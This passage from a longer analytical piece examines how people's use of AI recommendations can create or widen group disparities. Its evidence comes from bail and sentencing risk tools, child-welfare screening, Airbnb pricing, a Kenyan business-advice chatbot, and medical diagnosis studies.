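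Wilson and colleagues tried a remedy aimed at the user's own attitudes. Half of their participants took an implicit-association test, which many employers use in training on unconscious bias, before screening résumés, and half took it afterwards. The test compares how quickly a person sorts words and pictures when, for example, White names share a key with high-status words and when the pairing is reversed. People who took the test first were about 13 percentage points more likely to choose mostly Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs than people who took it afterwards.

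The 13-point figure calls for caution because none of the individual comparisons behind it was significant. The order of the tasks did have a significant effect overall, changing how far choices depended on a job's status. Participants' scores on the test also did not predict their decisions. If the test worked, it may have done so by reminding participants that race was at issue, and a plain notice might do as well. Choices shifted overall, whatever the advice, so the results do not show that the test made people less likely to follow a biased system.

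The newest test is of a remedy that tells users about the tool's bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 lay people in the United States each decide whether to grant or deny parole under three conditions: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a "fairness explanation". The explanation was a chart showing how biased the system was, against which ethnic group, and which features contributed most. Daish and colleagues made up both the recommendations and the charts, and balanced them so that neither favored any group.

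Daish and colleagues measured fairness by comparing how often each participant denied parole to Black and to white candidates, recording the size of the difference regardless of direction. The average difference was 27.1 percentage points when people worked alone, 18.8 with recommendations, and 14.4 with both recommendations and explanations. Differences between male and female candidates also shrank. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer. Agreement with the AI barely changed (58.9% without explanations and 56.6% with them), overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, and participants rated the system with explanations as harder to use.

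The increasing number of decisions can explain the apparent improvement. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with explanations. Even an unbiased person will deny parole at a somewhat higher rate to one group by chance, and this difference tends to be larger when there are fewer cases. If someone decided every case by tossing a coin, the average difference would be about 27 percentage points with 4 candidates from each group, 20 points with 8 candidates and 14 points with 16.

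Those figures almost match the ones Daish and colleagues observed for race. They ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but the close match suggests otherwise. Fairness explanations might still help, but to test this, an experimenter would need to give every condition the same number of cases and record which group each participant favored.

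## When officials override the tool: evidence from courts and child welfare

A company whose algorithm turns out to be biased can reply that a person makes the final decision. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) gives the example of the American health algorithm that directed less support to Black patients. The company responsible said its recommendation was only one of many things used to choose patients for extra care. This defense treats human discretion as a safeguard. The laboratory results on selective adherence suggest that discretion can also introduce bias, but most participants were lay people whose decisions affected nobody. Courts and child welfare agencies have used risk scores for years, and their records show what officials do when someone's freedom or family is at stake.

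### Two arguments about discretion

The argument against discretion has three premises.

1. A tool gives the same recommendation for everyone with the same score.
2. Officials override that recommendation more often to the disadvantage of one group than of another.
3. People with the same score are alike in every respect that should affect the decision.

If all three conditions hold, overrides create an unfair disparity, and officials would be fairer if they followed the tool. There is some reason to expect overrides to be uneven. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes large urban courts with unmanageable caseloads, where stereotypes become a routine part of pretrial hearings.

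The argument for discretion starts from the tool's limits.

1. A tool makes mistakes, and it serves only the aim that its designers gave it.
2. Officials know facts that the tool lacks, or have other legitimate aims.
3. Officials override the tool mainly because of those facts and aims.

If these premises hold, overrides correct the tool's errors, and removing officials' discretion would do harm. The two sides can agree that tools err and that officials override them unevenly, but they disagree about whether a score captures everything that matters and why officials depart from it.

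### Kentucky's checklist

Until 2013, Kentucky used a checklist called the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. After each arrest, a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant and answered yes-or-no questions, twelve in the March 2011 version. A pending case added 7 points and a past conviction for felony escape added 3. A history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2, as did the lack of a verified local address. No question asked about race. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 to 24 high risk. Within 24 hours the officer phoned a judge and could share the risk level but not the points. The judge then set bail in a few minutes.

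At first the risk level came with no recommendation. In June 2011 a state law, House Bill 463, recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk." The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the score was calculated. Following the recommendation would require a large change, because 90% of defendants had low or moderate scores and judges had been setting bail without money for only 32%.

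Most judges did not comply. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that full compliance would have raised the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but report that it rose by 4. Stevenson's own article, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), instead reports a rise of 4 points for all defendants, 9 for low-risk defendants, and 7 for moderate-risk defendants. Even the 9-point rise is far short of 37. Within a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the law. The median judge waived money bail for only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges did so for more than 70%, and others almost never did.

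Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the use of bail without money by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, a larger change than in the release rate. The likely reason is that many defendants can pay bail, so waiving the payment saves them money without changing whether they are released.

### A racial gap at equal scores

To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, before and after June 2011. Anything that affected all defendants alike, such as crowded jails, should not affect this comparison. The recommendation raised the rate of bail without money by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for Black defendants. The difference of about 8 points is statistically significant and appears across the range of low and moderate scores.

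Part of the racial gap came from the checklist. Black defendants had an average score of 6.4, compared with 5.3 for white defendants, mainly because more of them had missed court dates or had felony or violent convictions. Fewer of them therefore qualified for the lenient recommendation. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive bail without money. They were actually 9.3 percentage points less likely, so most of the gap came from the judges' decisions.

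The racial gap was much smaller before the law, when judges set bail without money for 31.2% of white defendants and 29.8% of Black defendants. Treatment was more equal only because judges required money from about seven in ten defendants of either race. The recommendation helped Black defendants too, though about half as much as it helped white defendants. Judging the reform by the racial gap alone would therefore favor the earlier system, which was harsher on both groups.

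Equal scores do not guarantee equal risk. If Black defendants with a score of 8 missed court more often than white defendants with the same score, some of the overrides could have been accurate. Albright compares bail decisions at equal scores, not defendants' later behavior, which is hard to compare because courts can observe it only for people whom judges release. But the same checklist was in use before the law, and judges then treated Black and white defendants with the same score much alike. If they had believed that the score understated Black defendants' risk, a gap in bail decisions should have appeared then.

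These racial estimates come from the March 2024 version of the working paper. Albright's 2025 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* has no section on race and focuses on how much recommendations change decisions overall.

### Different treatment or different judges?

The obvious explanation is selective adherence in the strict sense, meaning that each judge followed the advice more readily for white defendants. The Intercept (2020) reported an earlier finding that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told the reporter that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants, while "for Black defendants, it was interpreted as a signal of higher risk".

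When Albright compared only defendants who came before the same judge, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently was a minor part of the difference. Most of it arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for all defendants. The share of defendants who are Black is below 5% in over half of Kentucky's counties and above 30% in a handful.

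Racial gaps can arise even when every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one judge follows the tool's lenient recommendation for 60% of defendants, regardless of race, and sees 95 white defendants and 5 Black ones. A second judge follows it for 30%, also regardless of race, and sees 70 white defendants and 30 Black ones. Across both courts, 47% of white defendants and 34% of Black defendants benefit from the recommendation, a gap that an audit of either judge alone would miss.

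This is still a systematic disadvantage, and it seems unfair, since two people with the same record and score can receive different bail because of the county where police arrested them. But it calls for a different remedy, because training judges to notice racial prejudice would do little about a gap that arises between courts.

It is less clear why those judges responded less. Albright tested whether judges' experience, race and gender, contested elections, local crime and past rates of missed court dates could explain the pattern. The relationship remained similar in size but lost statistical significance once the analysis included whether a county was rural. Race and urban residence overlap in Kentucky, so the data cannot fully separate their effects. Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation gives judges less political protection in racially mixed places.

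### Recommendations as political cover

Kentucky's judges are elected, and their mistakes are not equally visible. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge's name may be in the news. If a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble, nobody can ever know. Albright builds this into a simple model in which a judge requires money when

chance of misconduct if released × cost of misconduct > chance of detention if money is required × cost of detention

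The judge weighs two risks to their own reputation. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, which would bring the judge 10 units of blame, and a 50% chance of being unable to pay bail, which would bring 3. The expected blame is 2 units for misconduct and 1.5 for inability to pay, so the judge requires money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends leniency. If misconduct follows, the judge can say that the law advised the release, which reduces the blame from 10 units to 7. The expected blame for misconduct falls to 1.4, so the judge waives money bail, even though their opinion of the defendant hasn't changed.

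This model's prediction can be tested in Kentucky, where judges could already hear the risk level before recommendations were added in June 2011. If a recommendation only conveyed information, adding one should not have changed their decisions.

Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 points and those with 14 are nearly the same, but after the law only those with 13 received the lenient recommendation. Before the law, when the two groups differed only in their risk label and some features of their records, being just below the line raised the chance of bail without money by 6.5 percentage points. After the law, the increase was 12.7 percentage points. The difference, 6.2 percentage points, is the estimated effect of the recommendation itself, and it is large compared with the 16% of defendants with 14 points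 who received bail without money.

However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone increased lenient bail by 30–40% for cases near the cutoff. The paper's 2024 version estimated 50%. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges could already see without a checklist that these defendants were low risk, so the increase probably did not come from new information.

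There is therefore good evidence that recommendations change decisions, but weaker evidence that they do so by reducing blame. Judges might also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because it was slightly easier than giving a reason to override it. Either motive would produce the same figures.

Evidence from Virginia weakly supports the blame explanation. In the early 2000s the state adopted a tool for sentencing sex offenders. It could lengthen the recommended sentence for people with high scores but could not shorten it for anyone, yet sentences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, suggest that a low score may have protected lenient judges from blame by serving as a second opinion. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender made notorious by political attack advertisements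 in the 1980s. Judges they interviewed said they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have.

The cover that a risk tool gives officials can also harm defendants. A prosecutor in Milwaukee faced calls for removal after his office requested low bail for a man who then killed six people. Critics complained in part that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. An official who remembers such a case has good reason to accept every harsh recommendation, including the wrong ones. This makes the power to override a much weaker safeguard for people whom the tool wrongly labels dangerous.

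### Virginia: longer sentences for some, leniency for others

Virginia's other sentencing tool was meant to make sentences more lenient. In 2002 the legislature wanted to keep the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk out of jail or prison. The tool covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses who would otherwise have faced jail or prison under the state's sentencing guidelines. It recommended an alternative, such as probation, for those with low scores, but judges could refuse.

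The scores did influence judges. People just below the cutoff for low risk were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and the overall incarceration rate did not fall. Longer sentences for people with high scores canceled out the shorter ones. Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that reoffending declined.

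Judges departed from the scores in systematic ways. In the *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published article, Stevenson and Doleac report that Black defendants received sentences about 27% longer than other defendants with the same risk score. Differences in offenses and records, and differences between judges, explained part of this gap. After controlling for the guidelines' recommended sentence and the individual judge, the gap was about 12%.

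Defendants with equal scores may still differ in risk, which could explain the difference in their sentences. To test this, Stevenson and Doleac built a second risk score that used more information, including race, to predict new felony convictions. If Black defendants had been riskier than the official score implied, accounting for the second score should have shrunk the difference in sentences, but the difference barely changed. This only partly answers the objection, because neither score predicts well. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, the second score ranks them correctly 59% of the time and the official score 58%, compared with 50% by chance.

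Adopting the tool did not detectably widen the racial gap across the state. Judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly, and they continued to do so. In the 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac report that the gap did widen in the courts where the tool had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges treated them more harshly at the same score. The abstract of the published 2024 version does not mention race. The appendix to that version repeats the statewide test with different periods and comparison groups and finds no significant results. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths.

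With young defendants, judges departed from the tool in the opposite direction. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but many courts treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac simulated the outcomes if judges had followed every recommendation and compared them with what judges did. The figures are the tool's effect on defendants under 23 relative to older ones.

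| | Chance of incarceration | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | +4 points | +12% |
| Full compliance (simulated) | +15 points | +53% |

These are the 2019 figures. The simulation depends on assumptions about the sentences judges would have given under full compliance. Under other assumptions in the later appendix, the simulated rise in incarceration ranges from 7.6 to 15.8 points, well above the 4 points that occurred. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac describe the departures as signs of "alternative objectives" and conclude that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young people.

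Judges departed from the score in a consistent direction for both groups, toward leniency for young defendants and toward harshness for Black defendants. These patterns are statistically alike but morally different, because age bears on how much punishment someone deserves, at least according to a long tradition in sentencing, and race does not. A court that measured only departures from the score would flag both patterns but could not tell which one to correct. Banning all overrides would have removed the leniency along with the harshness.

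### Child welfare screeners who caught errors

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years and displays the result as a score from 1 to 20.

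For a time, a software fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so screeners saw wrong scores for some children. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reconstructed the correct scores and compared them with the displayed ones. Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

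This is some of the best evidence that screeners can use their discretion to correct a tool's mistakes, because nobody had designed the errors to be easy to spot. The screeners had information that did not depend on the faulty inputs, including what the caller had just told them. But the finding is about errors in general, and overrides that correct errors may not reduce a racial gap.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues analyzed four years of decisions and interviewed screeners. If the algorithm had decided alone, the share of reports sent for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. Screeners said they considered a family's whole situation and made allowances for what the algorithm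 could not take into account.

Screeners could have narrowed the racial gap by overriding the tool at random. By the same arithmetic as for the judges' release rates, a 20-point gap would shrink to 9 points if screeners followed 75% of recommendations to investigate and 70% of recommendations not to, whatever the child's race. The interviews suggest that Allegheny's screeners chose their overrides more carefully than that, but the narrower gap alone does not show it.

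The comparison is also against a policy the county never adopted, in which the score alone decides, so it does not show whether screeners treated families more equally with the tool than without it. A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement, because an investigation can either protect a child or needlessly frighten a family. To know whether the overrides helped, the county would have to learn which children were in danger.

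Kentucky's judges, by contrast, widened a potential gap of 3.3 points to 9.3. Random overrides cannot explain this, because they would have made the gap smaller. Several differences between the two places might matter. Judges had a few minutes on the phone and never saw the defendant, while screeners had the caller's account and the county's records. Judges also had to win elections. No study has compared the two places directly, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

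### How often overrides improve accuracy

Allegheny's screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores, but this does not show how many of their overrides were good. In the 2023 working paper *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang measured whether each bail judge's overrides made decisions more or less accurate than the algorithm's recommendations. They judged accuracy by defendants' misconduct before trial.

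Overrides made decisions less accurate for 90% of the judges, most of whom did no better than if they had picked their exceptions at random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm did not have. They also reacted less to dramatic events. Judges in general became harsher in unrelated cases after police arrested a local defendant for a violent crime.

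These results seriously weaken the claim that discretion is a safeguard, because they suggest that only a minority of judges use it well and that a typical override adds noise. They also weaken the case for abolishing overrides, since that would waste what the best judges know. A court could instead track judges' records and give more freedom to those whose overrides turn out well. Judges would probably resist this, and a judge with few cases could look good or bad by luck.

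The Virginia evidence shows that a measure of accuracy can miss a judge's other goals. A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old despite a high risk score may know that the risk is high. If the teenager reoffends, a researcher who counts only reoffending will record the decision as an error in prediction, even though the judge had a different goal. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may have overestimated judges' mistakes for this reason. This applies less to bail than to sentencing, because the law gives bail a narrower purpose, which is to make sure that defendants return to court and that the public is safe. But Stevenson and Doleac expect that reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions too.

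### Telling useful overrides from harmful ones

An override is more likely to help when the official has relevant information that the tool lacks. Allegheny's screeners had such information, and the most accurate judges apparently did too. A Kentucky judge who told the officer "flight risk" added no new information, because the checklist already estimated the risk that a defendant would miss court. A more useful record would include the new fact, such as a job that starts on Monday, so that someone could later check whether similar overrides turned out well.

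A legitimate aim can justify an override even when the official has no new information. Leniency toward young defendants qualifies because judges can defend it in public and apply it to all of them. Whether judges do apply it equally needs checking. If they were lenient mainly toward young white defendants, a legitimate aim would produce an unfair result, and the average for all young defendants would not reveal it.

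Incentives affect how well officials use their information and aims. In Kentucky, according to The Intercept, nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. But voters could punish a judge for mistakenly being lenient. Under those conditions, a judge with real doubts about a harsh recommendation has less reason to override it than a judge who wants to override a lenient one.

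Changing those incentives may do more than improving the tool. Stevenson and Doleac point to New Jersey, where the jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. Judges there owe their jobs to the governor, and two successive governors supported the reform. The case shows that a risk tool can accompany a large drop in detention when judges have less to fear from following its lenient advice. But New Jersey changed many other rules at the same time, so we can't conclude that appointing judges caused the drop.

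## Unequal gains from the same AI

Judges, screeners and recruiters use AI to decide about other people, while shopkeepers, landlords and patients use it for themselves. Some of the second group gain much more than others, even when the AI treats them all alike. Some people never use it, some act on advice that doesn't suit them, and some carry out good advice badly. If such differences put a group at a systematic and unfair disadvantage, they are a second route to emergent bias, which can happen without anyone being prejudiced.

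### Use, choice and application

Suppose a free AI adviser suggests ways for small shops to earn more. Let u be the share of a group that uses it, and s the share of those users who act on a suggestion that suits their shop. A suitable suggestion brings in v dollars a week, and an unsuitable one loses c dollars. Averaged over the whole group, including people who never use the adviser,

average gain = u × (s × v − (1 − s) × c)

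| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Use the adviser (u) | 50% | 30% |
| Users who act on a suitable suggestion (s) | 60% | 50% |
| Weekly gain from a suitable suggestion (v) | $100 | $80 |
| Weekly loss from an unsuitable one (c) | $50 | $50 |
| Average weekly gain per user | $40 | $15 |
| Average weekly gain for the whole group | $20 | $4.50 |

The gap between the groups is $15.50 a week. If group B used the adviser as often as group A, the gap would shrink to $12.50. If group B also made equally good choices, it would shrink to $6, which comes from differences in how well people apply good advice. A company that counted only sign-ups would detect only the smallest part of the gap, the $3 from unequal use. The size of each part depends on the order in which one removes the differences.

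More use can also do harm. If only a quarter of group B's users acted on a suitable suggestion, the average user would lose $17.50 a week, and every new user would add to the group's losses.

### Who switches the tool on

In 2015 the rental platform Airbnb introduced Smart Pricing, a free, optional tool that adjusts a property's nightly price to expected demand. Zhang, Mehta and colleagues studied its effect on Black and white hosts in *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (2021). They followed about 9,000 properties in seven US cities for 25 months. ShortTermRentalz, a trade publication, reports that hosts adopted the tool for 2,118 of them.

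Before the tool arrived, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts with similar properties in similar places. Mehta writes in *Can AI address racial disparity in pricing?* that both groups charged similar prices, but Black hosts had 20% fewer bookings. On average, the tool lowered adopters' prices by 5.7% and raised their revenue by 8.6%. It cut prices by about as much for both groups, but Black hosts gained more bookings as a result. Their revenue rose by $13.92 a night, compared with $5.22 for white hosts, according to the Rotman Insights Hub at Mehta's university. This narrowed the revenue gap among adopters by 71.3%.

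However, Black hosts were 41% less likely to adopt the tool, and across all hosts the revenue gap grew after its introduction, by 20% according to Tech Brew (2021). Zhang and colleagues attribute the growth to the difference in adoption.

The averages above are not enough to support this. If 25% of white hosts adopted the tool, a 41% lower rate would mean that about 15% of Black hosts did. The average gain across all hosts, including those who didn't adopt it, would then be $1.31 for white hosts and $2.05 for Black hosts, which would narrow the gap slightly. For unequal adoption alone to widen the gap, Black hosts would have to be at least 63% less likely to adopt the tool. Something else probably contributed. Hosts without the tool may have lost bookings to neighbors who had cut their prices, or the gap may have been growing for unrelated reasons. The 41% could also understate the raw difference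 in adoption if it compares only similar hosts. It is safer to conclude that low adoption greatly limited how much the tool reduced the gap than that it widened the gap.

Adoption was also voluntary, so the hosts who chose the tool may have been those with the most to gain from it. Mehta reports that Black hosts in the top quarter by socioeconomic status were the least likely to adopt it and did not stand to earn more by doing so. Black hosts in the other three quarters did stand to earn more, so those who declined the tool gave up income.

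Tech Brew notes that it is unclear why Black hosts adopted the tool less. One general possibility is that a tool's design suits some people's habits better than others'. In *Diverse Humans and Human-AI Interaction*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed the responses of 1,016 people to descriptions of AI products that followed or broke published design guidelines, such as making clear what a system can do. They grouped people by traits such as attitude to risk and confidence with computers. Some guidelines helped everyone about equally, but others helped one kind of user more. The traits were also more common in some gender and age groups than in others. The participants read about imaginary products, so the results show how people expected to react, not what they would adopt.

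Familiarity with generative AI also varies widely between the groups studied. In a 2026 trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 95.6% of the 68 students had used a language model before. Surveys cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that about one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month. Low use matters more for people who have no doctor to call, so the rate alone does not show who is missing out. Whether users gain anything from the tool also matters.

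### What Kenyan businesses did with the same advice

Weaker businesses in Kenya used an AI adviser as much as stronger ones did, and seem to have lost money by using it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. In 2023 they recruited 640 owners of small businesses, including farms, food stalls and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. A randomly chosen half could use WhatsApp to question an assistant built on GPT-4, then a leading language model, which gave three to five suggestions per answer. The other half received a standard business guide, which almost nobody mentioned using. The researchers then surveyed both halves repeatedly about their revenues and profits.

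The latest version, the *Management Science* article *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant had no detectable effect on average. But owners whose businesses had performed below the median before the experiment did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than similar owners without it (the 2024 working paper estimated 8%). Those above the median may have done over 15% better with it.

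The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones. In the article's online appendix, Otis and colleagues adjusted for having run several tests. The loss remained statistically significant (p = 0.02), as did the difference between the two groups, but the gain did not (p = 0.09). They found no significant difference in the assistant's effect between men and women, or between owners who already used ChatGPT every week and those who did not.

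The two groups used the assistant in much the same way until they acted on its advice. In the 2024 analysis, 88% of the weaker group and 84% of the stronger group asked at least one question, and they received about 22 and 26 suggestions on average, respectively. Otis and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which group an owner belonged to, but it did no better than guessing from either the owner's questions or the assistant's answers.

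Owners of weaker and stronger businesses then made different changes. Among weaker businesses, 39% of owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, and the assistant raised that share by 11.8 percentage points. Owners of stronger businesses described changes more specific to their trade. One internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and another owner found a different source of power for blackouts.

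A discount can easily reduce profit. A shop that buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 earns 20. If it cuts the price by 10%, it earns 10 and has to sell twice as many to make the same profit. Lower prices raised revenue on Airbnb, but Smart Pricing calculated each cut from demand data, whereas the Kenyan assistant had only the information about a business that its owner typed in.

This explanation is less certain than the financial results. The margin of error for the 11.8-point estimate runs from about 1 to 23 points, and the researchers did not measure which discounts lost money. Weaker businesses might also have had less cash to carry out a good idea, in which case part of the problem was applying advice rather than choosing it.

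The result differs from those of earlier experiments, in which the weakest workers usually gained most from AI. The Kenya researchers point out in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, that those experiments covered narrow tasks such as drafting emails, where people can often use the output almost unchanged. A business owner who asks AI how to earn more gets several plausible answers and has to judge which one fits the business. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School there is some evidence that human coaches can help with this. A newer model might give fewer bad suggestions, but it would still need enough information about the business to rank its suggestions.

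### Doctors and an equally accurate assistant

In medicine, one person often uses the AI tool and another benefits. For *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians from 39 countries. The doctors gave up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph of a skin disease. They then saw an AI system's suggestion and could put it first, add it to their list or ignore it. The basic system was right 47% of the time, and about equally often for light and dark skin.

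The suggestions helped both kinds of doctor. On the eight main diseases, dermatologists' first choice was right 27% of the time before they saw the basic system's suggestion and 36% afterwards. Primary-care physicians' accuracy rose from 13% to 22%.

Groh and colleagues found that before primary-care physicians saw the AI's suggestions, their first-choice diagnosis was right about 3 percentage points less often for dark skin than for light skin. The suggestions widened that gap by 5 points. The estimates imply that accuracy rose by roughly 3 points on dark skin and 8 on light skin, so patients with dark skin would benefit from the tool but fall further behind other patients. The gap did not widen significantly among dermatologists.

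Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which conditions they can rule out in dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for example, is typically red or pink on light skin but may be brown, black or purple on dark skin. A doctor who has learned to look for a red ring might reject a correct suggestion of Lyme disease when the ring is brown. The effect would resemble selective adherence, but the cause would be missing knowledge rather than a belief about the patient's group, so better training would be a more promising remedy than a warning about prejudice. The explanation fits the finding that primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin even without AI.

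The layout of the screen also affected accuracy. When the button for making the AI's suggestion the top diagnosis came last instead of first, the accuracy of AI-assisted top diagnoses was 12 percentage points lower among dermatologists and 7 points lower among primary-care physicians. The order of the buttons did not affect the gap between skin tones, but the effect on accuracy shows how much a tool's value depends on details that a test of the tool's own accuracy leaves out.

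The doctors had only a single photograph and could not examine or question patients, so the gap may be larger or smaller in a clinic. There is also little research on the underlying problem. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, searched two medical databases and found 16 eligible studies that compared the accuracy of doctors or students on light and dark skin.

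### When the public asks about symptoms

Without a doctor, people have to describe the problem and judge the answer themselves. Bean and colleagues tested how well 1,298 adults in the UK could do this. Each participant read everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. They then chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named possible conditions. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

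When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Even when a model mentioned a correct condition, many participants did not include it in their answer. The models typically offered two or more possibilities, about a third of them correct, and people were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones.

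Standard tests did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the scenarios. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than people and had difficulty with different scenarios.

The study compares models with their users, not one group of users with another. It therefore does not demonstrate bias. But it identifies two skills that a benefit depends on, describing a problem fully and recognizing a good answer, and any group with less practice at either would gain less. (How people phrase their questions can also change the answers, a separate problem that concerns the model's own behavior.)

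Medical training is one plausible source of such differences. In the rheumatology trial, students with a language model named the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. This benefit was far larger than the one Bean's participants got, but the two studies also used different models, cases and tasks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

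Doctors normally make up for a patient's incomplete account by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's first complaint and the tidy case descriptions on which developers test models. It cites a classic study in which doctors read the referral letter and took the history, then made a diagnosis that matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients. A model that asked good questions could narrow the gap for the people who have the most trouble describing their symptoms.

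The models in Bean's study date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable, but tests of newer models have often left out the users. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* tested models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, without human participants. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) likewise ran GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 models on written scenarios, and argues that the format of a test affects how often models appear to underestimate an emergency. These studies help explain what models can do, but they cannot show whether the public now gets better results, because the failures that Bean and colleagues found arose in the interaction between the model and the person.

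### Is a gap that people choose still bias?

Airbnb did not stop any host from using Smart Pricing, which was free and let hosts keep some control by setting a minimum price. According to the argument from choice, a host who turns it down gives up a benefit voluntarily and has not been treated unfairly, so the revenue gap is a disparity but not bias. This argument has force, because some hosts had nothing to gain and others may have preferred to set their own prices. Calling every difference in uptake a bias would imply that everyone who declines is mistaken.

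This depends, though, on people knowing what they are turning down. Mehta notes that the algorithm is hard to assess because it is opaque, and that it does not guarantee a benefit. A host who declines because they cannot see the likely gain has not weighed that gain and rejected it. The same difficulty arises when people act rather than decline. The Kenyan owners freely chose to cut prices, but they wanted more profit, so their choice is little evidence of whether they accepted the result.

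According to the argument from foreseeable disadvantage, if a company can predict that a group will gain less for reasons unrelated to what its members want, and can prevent this at reasonable cost, then it is unfair for the company to leave the disadvantage in place. Friedman and Nissenbaum likewise demand that designers anticipate the probable contexts of use. Airbnb had a particular reason to address the disadvantage, since a company spokesperson told Tech Brew that reducing the earnings gap between white and Black hosts was one of the tool's purposes. Zhang urged managers to encourage adoption among Black hosts, warning in a release from Carnegie Mellon University (2021) that otherwise "an algorithm that could reduce disparities may end up increasing them."

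Foreseeing a gap does not by itself make it unfair. A company that sells running shoes can foresee that people who dislike running will gain nothing from them, and it wrongs nobody. The two arguments differ on why people do not use a tool. The argument from choice is right if the reason is a settled preference. The case for calling the gap bias is much stronger if people are poorly informed about the tool, lack the skills it requires, or find that its design suits others, because the disadvantage then has little to do with what they want.

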